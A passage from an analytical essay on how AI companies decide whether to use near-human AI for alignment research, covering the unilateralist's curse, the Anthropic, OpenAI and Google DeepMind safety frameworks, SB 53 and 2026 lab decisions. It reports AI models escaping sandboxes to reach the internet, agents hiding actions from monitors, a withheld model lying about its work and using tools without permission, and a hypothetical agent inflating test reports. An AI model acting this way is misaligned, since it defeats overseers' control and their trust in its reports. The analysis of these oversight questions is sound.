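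Williams and colleagues think that comparing a model with some baseline is generally sensible, and easier than measuring absolute risk. European transport regulation, for example, uses the principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But they find it unusual to use a competitor as the baseline. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

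### When the most optimistic company decides

Even if every developer is honest and wants only the common good, the one whose judgment errs most in favor of acting may act first. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* for any group whose members can each take an action that affects everyone.

Suppose five developers consider using an AI in a way whose true value to the world is −1. Each estimates the value with an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A developer will think the use is beneficial if its error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five thinks so is

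1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

So the harmful use will probably go ahead, even though each developer alone would get the answer right 84% of the time. The average of the five estimates would usually be a good guide, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high.

The curse affects an absolute bar too, since the company with the lowest estimate of *a* will be the first to think it has met the limit. Under a counterfactual bar, companies can disagree about more, because they also have to estimate *r* and *b*. If one company goes ahead by mistake, it may also raise the baseline risk for the others, making it easier for them to go ahead too.

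Developers can reduce the problem by comparing evidence before anyone acts, or by voting. In the example, a majority of the five would wrongly approve the use only about 3% of the time. Developers can also be more cautious without talking to each other. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, each of four agents should act only when its estimate is above about 1, rather than zero. If the five developers followed this rule, the chance that at least one took the harmful action would fall from 58% to about 11%. An action with a true value of +1 would still go ahead about 97% of the time.

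A vote among AI developers would have its own bias. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people cannot take an action because they earlier judged it a bad idea and never developed the ability. The companies that can build near-human AI are the ones that decided to try, so people who thought it too dangerous would have no vote.

*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone by listing people who did great good this way, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have had good effects in the past. They reply that people may once have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse happened to push them in the right direction. Some commenters on the essay add that the effects of new technology are increasingly global and hard to reverse.

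Giving every developer a veto would also lead to mistakes. If any of the five could block a use whose true value was +1, at least one would wrongly do so 58% of the time. However, a company can usually reverse a mistaken decision to hold back, but it can't reverse a catastrophe.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that institutions often limit the curse. A researcher who finds a promising drug can send it on for testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. But Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. His argument for worrying less about drugs is therefore little reason to worry less about AI.

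### Judging one's own case

The errors discussed so far have been honest and random. But a company that judges its own case and gains from one answer is likely to err in its own favor.

The mistakes do not have to be large to change the answer. Suppose the true action risk *a* is 4%, the baseline risk is 20%, and the research would remove 10% of that baseline. The limit on *a* is about 2.4%, so the use fails. Suppose the company instead puts the action risk at 3%, the baseline at 25% and the share removed at 15%. The limit becomes about 4.8%, and the use passes easily. None of these mistakes alone would have changed the answer. A reviewer who checked each number separately might find all three reasonable and miss that they all favor the company.

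Secrecy makes *r* especially hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues explain how a company that wants to cite a competitor's weaker safeguards can misjudge that competitor. It may overestimate the abilities of the competitor's model because public claims can exaggerate them or come from tests that are not comparable. It may underestimate the competitor's safeguards because it cannot see them, or because they use a different technique that works equally well. Companies have trouble assessing even their own systems. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

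The nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, made this kind of mistake without any commercial motive. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium could produce an enormously explosive chain reaction. He thought the discovery threatened mankind and decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he changed his mind because the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the US would use the bomb offensively. In the terms used here, he had estimated *r* too high and *a* too low.

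Defenders can answer that an absolute bar distorts estimates too. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's risk assessment seemed to come under "distortive pressures" while the company still had a stricter policy. This might happen because a company that must stop whenever it concludes that a risk is too high has a strong reason to avoid that conclusion. Karnofsky also worries that staff who think a rule is unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose.

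This is a fair objection to assuming that a fixed limit makes a company honest. But under an absolute bar, the company can bias only its estimate of *a*, which outsiders can check if it gives them access to the AI. A counterfactual standard also depends on estimates about rivals, which outsiders can't check in the same way because the company can't give them access to its rivals.

### If only the careful companies hold back

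Defenders of the comparison can accept all of these problems and still have a good answer, which is that an absolute bar restrains only the companies that accept it. If careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones may build the most powerful AI. Anthropic has made this argument against pausing unilaterally. In its policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

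How good this answer is depends on what the careful company would lose by waiting. Suppose its AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if it went ahead now, and 4% if it first met an absolute bar. A careless rival's AI would carry a 30% risk. If *q* is the chance that the rival takes the lead during the wait, the risk with waiting is

(1 − *q*) × 4% + *q* × 30%

This is below 10% as long as *q* is less than about 23%. The reply therefore works best for a company that has a lead, but one shorter than the time it needs to meet the bar. It is weaker for a company with a two-year lead and a six-month wait, which can probably be careful without losing its lead, and for a company that is already behind, which has no lead to protect.

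The reply also assumes that rivals would not slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race toward superintelligence, with a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control if a racing state wins. If the states are equally capable, the race is winner-take-all and the outcome is fairly predictable, a joint pause in the model is stable once a loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But a state would pause while the other raced only if a loss of control were nearly nine times as bad.

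Between these figures, each state would pause if the other did and race if it did not. Each can correctly say that stopping alone would be a mistake, and both end up racing when they would rather have paused. Some people therefore propose limits that several developers would accept together.

A large lead changes the result. If the leading state would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, it would pause even against a racing rival once a loss of control was about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The other state would keep racing until a loss of control was about 3.6 times as bad. Between those thresholds, only the leader pauses, as defenders of the comparison fear, but on the model's assumptions it is still right to do so. Roussel and colleagues' preprint treats the race as a single decision by two states, and they expect that with more states, there would be fewer conditions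 under which a state would pause.

A lone pause might still help if it persuaded others to take the danger seriously. Karnofsky can imagine this becoming the best option, but he expects a long "grey zone" in which nobody can make a convincing case that the risk is either low or high. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that certain risks were low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial and other efforts, it still lacked compelling evidence that they were high. A company that paused during such a period might appear to be raising a false alarm.

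The reply is weakest when many companies use it. If only one or two developers are careful, it may be important that they stay ahead. But if five developers each consider themselves the careful one, they all have the same excuse to go ahead, even though some of them must be the competitors the others are worried about.

The counterfactual comparison is also an argument for staying in the AI race, which is a larger question than whether to use one AI for alignment research. A company could keep its AI out of the riskiest alignment work, at least for a while, without giving up its lead, and its rivals would gain little. But the company would lose help in making its own next system safe, so it would have to justify using the AI for this work mainly by how much it needs that help.

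## What companies' written safety rules require

Suppose a company has just trained a new model, and a research director wants to use it for alignment experiments. She should be able to find out what has to happen first from the company's safety framework, a published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI. Much of the content of these frameworks concerns risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, which have little to do with her request, so she would have to piece together an answer from several provisions.

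### Anthropic's earlier promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund point out that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The promise was an absolute standard in form, although it gave no number for "acceptable". It also put the burden of proof on the company, which from October 2024 had to make a positive case that each model was still far enough below the danger thresholds.

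Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company would act promptly to reduce interim risk to an acceptable level if it could not put certain required protections in place immediately.

The provision closest to the research director's question was a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic then had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how it had reduced them. A near-human AI doing alignment research could easily have crossed this threshold, in which case Anthropic would have needed something much like a safety case.

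On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, just as the threshold was about to matter, version 3.0 of the policy removed it. A complete rewrite presumably took longer than two weeks, so the timing does not show that Anthropic was trying to escape the rule.

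The old promise also had an exception for competitors. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy. If another developer had passed one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own protections and would then press the US government to act. The earlier policy therefore set an absolute standard that Anthropic could replace with one based on what other developers did, though many readers took it for an unconditional promise.

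### What version 3 changed

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It keeps the main change from February, when Anthropic stopped promising to hold its own models to an acceptable level of absolute risk regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem and argues that careless developers would set the pace if it paused alone. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

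The policy now separates what Anthropic promises to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker protections and will adopt the strongest only if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because Anthropic expects that it will often not know which situation it is in. When it does not know, it now keeps the weaker protections, whereas under the old policy it would have kept the strong ones.

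One of the new thresholds almost exactly describes the use of AI in alignment research. It covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage, and Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems used inside AI companies. Such a system could manipulate its successor's training and the evidence the company uses to judge whether the successor is safe. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. This would be an absolute standard, and developers would have to show that they meet it. For its own systems, however, Anthropic plans only to describe their capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk. It expects to meet its own recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

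Another threshold covers automated research and development. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic calls such models "highly capable". It warns that by then AI may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so assessors should consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar worry, but they are also concerned about honest mistakes.

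The threshold is much higher than AI R&D-4, and near-human AI could do a great deal of alignment research without reaching it. Under version 3.4, progress that is faster than Anthropic would have made without AI is not enough to meet the threshold if the overall pace is constant or slowing. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Straits Times report on Anthropic's new 14-day waiting period, mentions METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding would not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy also compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much.

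Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment of highly capable models in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will wait until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until it has matched or exceeded their efforts to reduce risk.

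Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind. In other situations it would "strongly consider" pausing, but that wording leaves the decision to its judgment.

These conditions are narrower than a careful comparison of risks would justify. In the earlier example of a company racing a careless rival, waiting was safer if the rival had less than about a 23% chance of taking the lead. A company that put the chance at 15% should therefore wait, but the policy would let it go ahead because the company could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor would catch up soon.

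### What Anthropic's risk reports must show

For models below the highest threshold, the main safeguard is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers internal models if Anthropic determines that they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model running a few supervised experiments might not be covered.

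The research director would not have to wait for a published report before using the model. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report also reviews decisions made since the last one to use such models internally. Outsiders can then criticize the decision, but the model may already have spent weeks doing the research.

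Anthropic's safety rules require it to estimate, for each kind of threat, the absolute risk that remains after its precautions. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems.

Weighing risks against benefits in this way could permit more than a counterfactual bar does. The counterfactual bar counts only reductions in the risk of catastrophe, while Anthropic refers to "benefits to the world", which could include faster medical research. A model that slightly increased the total risk of catastrophe could therefore pass if Anthropic thought it did enough good in other ways.

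Anthropic must explain more if it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. It must compare its capabilities and precautions with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits, "if any", of continuing. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

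Unlike the counterfactual bar, this still does not require the total risk to fall. The benefits section is the natural place to show that the research would lower risk from other sources, but the policy does not require this for approval.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report and the decisions that follow from it. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. That seems sensible, since a company can most easily favor itself in this kind of analysis. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks for it.

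The board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a further policy framework on the pace of AI development.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3 but later viewed it more favorably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think it is better to be open about this than to retain a promise to pause and then invoke the exception. A company relying on the exception would have been tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. This is a good defense of Anthropic's candor, but it does not make the new rules stricter. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals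 or board approval for every model above a certain capability level.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous capabilities. In its announcement, OpenAI said that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

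Under the framework, OpenAI also "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, it can do so only if the overall level of risk does not increase. This condition makes the clause stricter than Anthropic's marginal risk analysis but slightly weaker than a counterfactual bar, which requires the risk to fall.

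The clause makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI may add little risk by relaxing a similar protection on its own model. But a competitor's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's own research AI less likely to sabotage an experiment or escape. Loosening internal restrictions in response would normally raise the overall risk, unless the research reduced some other risk by at least as much. Taken literally, the condition on overall risk would rule out most uses of the clause for internal research.

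It is less clear whether OpenAI meant the clause to cover internal use. Only a competitor's release triggers it, so a competitor's reckless use of an unreleased model would not. But the requirements that OpenAI may adjust could include internal ones, since the clause does not limit them to released products. The framework covers marginal risk in one section and safeguards before internal use and further development in the next, which suggests that OpenAI treats them as separate questions.

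*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, praises the framework's prominent treatment of misalignment during internal deployment. But it also points out that the framework's sections on safeguards generally do not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI could therefore follow its rules and still accept very weak evidence that a model is safe to use for research.

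These rules may be out of date. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical level of cyber capability. By November, OpenAI had added the safety cases and the review before internal deployment described earlier. The company asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

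That review might come too late for the research director. OpenAI defines internal deployment as employees using a model for practical work, but its research stage includes using models in sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. An AI could plausibly do alignment experiments in a sandbox before the review. The sandbox would make escape less likely, but people could still believe a false result and rely on it when they train the next model.

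### Google DeepMind's baseline

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework compares risks differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares version 3.0, from September 2025, with the other two companies' policies. The framework's cyber threshold depends on whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind measures this against a world without generative AI, so the baseline does not move when a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

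The fixed baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem of many small increases in danger, at least for cyberattacks. But the threshold determines when a model becomes dangerous enough to need special attention, not whether to go ahead with it. A company could measure a danger against a fixed baseline and still cite its competitors when deciding how much of that danger to accept.

Google DeepMind writes that its framework will effectively reduce society's risk only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. This is an observation about collective action, like Anthropic's, and does not by itself allow DeepMind to use weaker protections when others do.

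The framework also covers automated AI research and development, the category most relevant to a near-human alignment researcher. However, Anterola and colleagues' comparison does not establish whether a safety case for such research could take marginal risk into account. Marginal risk is harder to apply to this research than to cyberattacks. All of the risk that an AI sabotages a company's research is additional compared with a world without generative AI, where no AI could do so. The same risk might look small if the reference point is a competitor's similar AI.

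The table compares how the three companies' rules would apply to the research director's request.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025, with the review process of November 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 |
| Trigger | An internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks, or does large-scale autonomous research | A model reaches a High or Critical capability level, or moves from research to internal deployment | A model reaches a capability threshold |
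| Fixed limit | No number. A strong safety argument if a highly capable model has a clear lead | No number. Safeguards must be sufficient | No number in the cyber threshold, which refers to "severe scale" |
| Comparison allowed | Risks against benefits, and marginal risk relative to other developers | Requirements may change after a competitor's unsafe release if overall risk does not rise | Added cyber harm relative to a world without generative AI. Unclear for approving research |
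| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if marginal risk is important | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear |
| Internal research use | Covered, but the published analysis may come after the use begins | Covered by a safety review, though sandboxed research may come first. Unclear whether the adjustment clause applies | Automated research is a risk category. Unclear what approval internal use needs |

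### What two reviews of the frameworks found

Other researchers have also struggled to find fixed limits in these policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The team quoted the relevant text and explained its reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

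Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could improve a lot by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues wrote before Anthropic released version 3 of its policy, so its current score may differ.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions, so even with a good estimate of *a*, the research director might not know whether the use is permitted. An explicit limit would also help outsiders notice if a company later weakened its standard.

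Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time. They also found that measures against loss of control were very underdeveloped and often amounted to plans for research. Phrases such as "may consider" left companies free to decide whether to pause. Seven of the twelve frameworks gave internal auditors no role.

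A careful company can still get a low score, because Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. They also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment, and AI risk management is young compared with aviation safety. But the research director needs a rule she can apply before the work begins, so vague commitments are a problem for her even if her company usually behaves well.

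Anterola and colleagues looked for thresholds that outsiders could compare and check. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success and $5 million of damage per success give an expected harm of $100 million a year. If AI raises this to 1,500 attempts with a 3% chance, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so AI adds $125 million a year.

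They found that this method could produce a usable cyber threshold, although many of the inputs are their own illustrative estimates. The evidence was too thin to do the same for biological weapons. They also found that the companies' existing cyber thresholds differed. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model adds, and Anthropic has had none since version 3.0 of its safety policy. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold.

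For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks that trend. They think a common threshold like this could already fit the wording of all three companies' rules. It would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by choosing a convenient definition. But a break in the trend only shows that AI progress has sped up, not how likely a catastrophe is, and an AI could mislead alignment researchers without speeding up progress. Companies could also agree on this threshold and still disagree about which safety standard to apply once a model crosses it.

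### What the law requires for internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to Stelling and colleagues, the act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers internal deployment, and it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. It therefore matters which document a company chooses as its legal framework. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Similarly, *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's practices fit the legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further.

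Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, says its compliance framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. If he is right, the framework, which California can enforce, does not restrict internal research use, and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which does address such use, is voluntary. Anthropic's announcement does not settle the question, because it lists AI sabotage and loss of control among the risks the framework covers, and both can arise during internal use, but it does not specify what Anthropic must do before using a model internally. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, which explains why the company might want weak obligations but does not rebut Calvin's criticism.

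Neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a level of acceptable risk for internal use. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by its size, for example more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but sets no maximum probability. It also requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. The European code requires companies that sign it to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office explaining how they decide which risks are acceptable, but leaves that decision to them. METR (2025) has published an example framework, drawn mainly from the code, in which a hypothetical developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The research director's company therefore chooses its own standard, though it has to document and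 report its decision.

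## Lab decisions in the second half of 2026

The law lets companies choose their own standard, so outsiders have to judge them partly by their actions. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI stopped and restarted the training of its most capable models and withheld a new model from release, while Anthropic limited what its newest models may work on. The companies gave reasons for these decisions, but those reasons do not prove which standard each company used. They may leave out commercial or legal motives, and the absolute and counterfactual standards often lead to the same decision.

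### OpenAI stops and restarts training

In September, one of OpenAI's research models got around the restrictions on its training environment and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and tool use for its most capable models while it looked for weaknesses in its defenses. It said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The pause therefore began around 20 September. A Russian news report, The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, gives that date for the incident itself. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean that OpenAI waited more than two weeks before stopping.

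OpenAI later used the pause to argue for common safety standards. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company cited the pause as an example of a choice it had to make without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as saying that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. A few days before the pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*.

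These statements fit an absolute standard, because OpenAI stopped when it found its own protections inadequate and accepted a competitive disadvantage, but a counterfactual standard could have led to the same pause. Suppose that continuing for 11 days with the faults unrepaired carried a 0.3% risk of catastrophe, and that repairs would cut this to 0.1%. If the delay added 0.05% by helping a less careful rival, pausing would still halve the risk. (These numbers are invented, like those in the later examples.) To apply a counterfactual standard properly, OpenAI would have had to estimate what its rivals would do with the extra time. A pause long enough for OpenAI to lose its lead would have been much better evidence that it was using an absolute standard.

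An absolute bar with a positive burden of proof would have required a strong argument, before the restart, that the remaining risk was below some fixed level. OpenAI's public account mainly describes faults that it found and repaired. It had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions.

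OpenAI also said the tests provided some evidence that its existing protections worked. It had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful, but there could still be a route that takes some effort, or an easy one that OpenAI's search missed.

A list of repaired faults can become part of a positive argument if it helps to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose two independent teams attack the same system. One finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so it has probably found about half of all the faults, and the total is about

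20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different faults between them, which leaves about five to find. But if both teams use copies of the same AI, they will tend to find the same faults and miss the same ones. The overlap will then be too large, and the estimate of how many remain will be too low.

Outside reviewers may find vulnerabilities that OpenAI's own agents miss. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of the company's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

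The decision to train models without live internet access supports a better safety argument, because it removes a source of danger and relies less on finding every fault. The Geek reports that models now practice browsing on a stored copy of the web. OpenAI still tests whether its strongest models can reach the real internet, since a disconnected system can also have faults.

OpenAI may have written a fuller safety case for the restart than it published, since Altman said in September that the company prepares explicit safety cases before some frontier reinforcement learning runs. But from what it has made public, OpenAI seems to have justified the restart mainly by pointing to the faults it had repaired, and the ban on internet access seems to be the strongest part of its positive argument for safety.

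OpenAI's September halt stopped its most capable models from using tools, which an AI needs to run experiments. News reports do not mention an exception for alignment work, so alignment research probably went back to relying on people and weaker models for the 11 days of the halt.

After the Hugging Face incident in July, when its agents broke into another company's systems during testing, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first. This seems a sensible way to favor alignment research, because the work resumed sooner but still had to meet the new security requirements.

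In August, OpenAI also described a monitoring rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. A company using AI for alignment research under these conditions should include that computing power when it estimates how much research it will get.

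### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. It told the Wall Street Journal that this was separate from the models whose training it had paused. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

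Altman described the decision to withhold the model as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. In November, however, OpenAI cited it as an example of holding a model back to meet safety standards. Both explanations can be true. Customers don't want an AI that lies about its work, so a company unconcerned about catastrophe might also have withheld this model.

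Jain compared the model with its predecessor, a test that doesn't exactly fit either the absolute or the counterfactual standard. An absolute standard would have required OpenAI to decide how much deception and unauthorized action it could tolerate, and to argue that a model within those limits was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Whether a model is better or worse than its predecessor doesn't determine whether it is safe enough. If OpenAI only required each model to be no worse than the last, it would accept whatever level of deception GPT-6 Astra already had.

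A counterfactual standard would have required estimating how the release would change total risk. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, which was more honest than its successor, so the release seems unlikely to have made anyone safer. It would probably have failed this standard even if it added very little risk.

OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. A base model is a model before the later training that shapes much of its behavior. The deception may have come from that later training. If so, OpenAI could plausibly remove it by training the base model differently. Keeping the base model therefore differs from letting GPT-6.1 Astra do research, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's staff use the withheld model for that.

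Still, the standard for release was stricter than for further internal work. This generally makes sense, because a released model reaches many more people, while a company can keep an unreleased one in a sandbox, watch it closely and shut it down. Researchers also need to work with a badly behaved model to find out what went wrong.

But these faults would matter more in alignment research than in most customers' work. If an agent lies to a customer about finishing some software, the customer will probably find out when the software fails. If an agent tests a new monitor five times but reports 50 tests, the false report could end up in the next model's safety case without anyone noticing. Such deception raises the action risk *a* and lowers *b*, the share of the other risk that the research removes. A company that withholds a model from customers because it is deceptive should therefore want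 a stronger argument before using it as an alignment researcher, even if it wants a weaker one before training the model further.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as Thezvi, welcomed the decision and suggested that Anthropic respond with a similar one. He thought Anthropic had a clear lead, and proposed that it release no new models in its larger Opus or Mythos lines until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. This suggestion fits a counterfactual standard well, since a company with a lead can wait at little risk. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, though there is no sign that it was following his advice.

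### Anthropic's waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at developing later models, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. The rule is a trial and exempts safety and security work, reportedly once the model has passed internal assessments. Amodei proposed that a future law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own.

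The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps build a more capable successor. A 14-day wait before each generation can work on the next would allow at most about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. A two-week wait matters much more if AI can build its successor in a few weeks than if a new generation takes six months.

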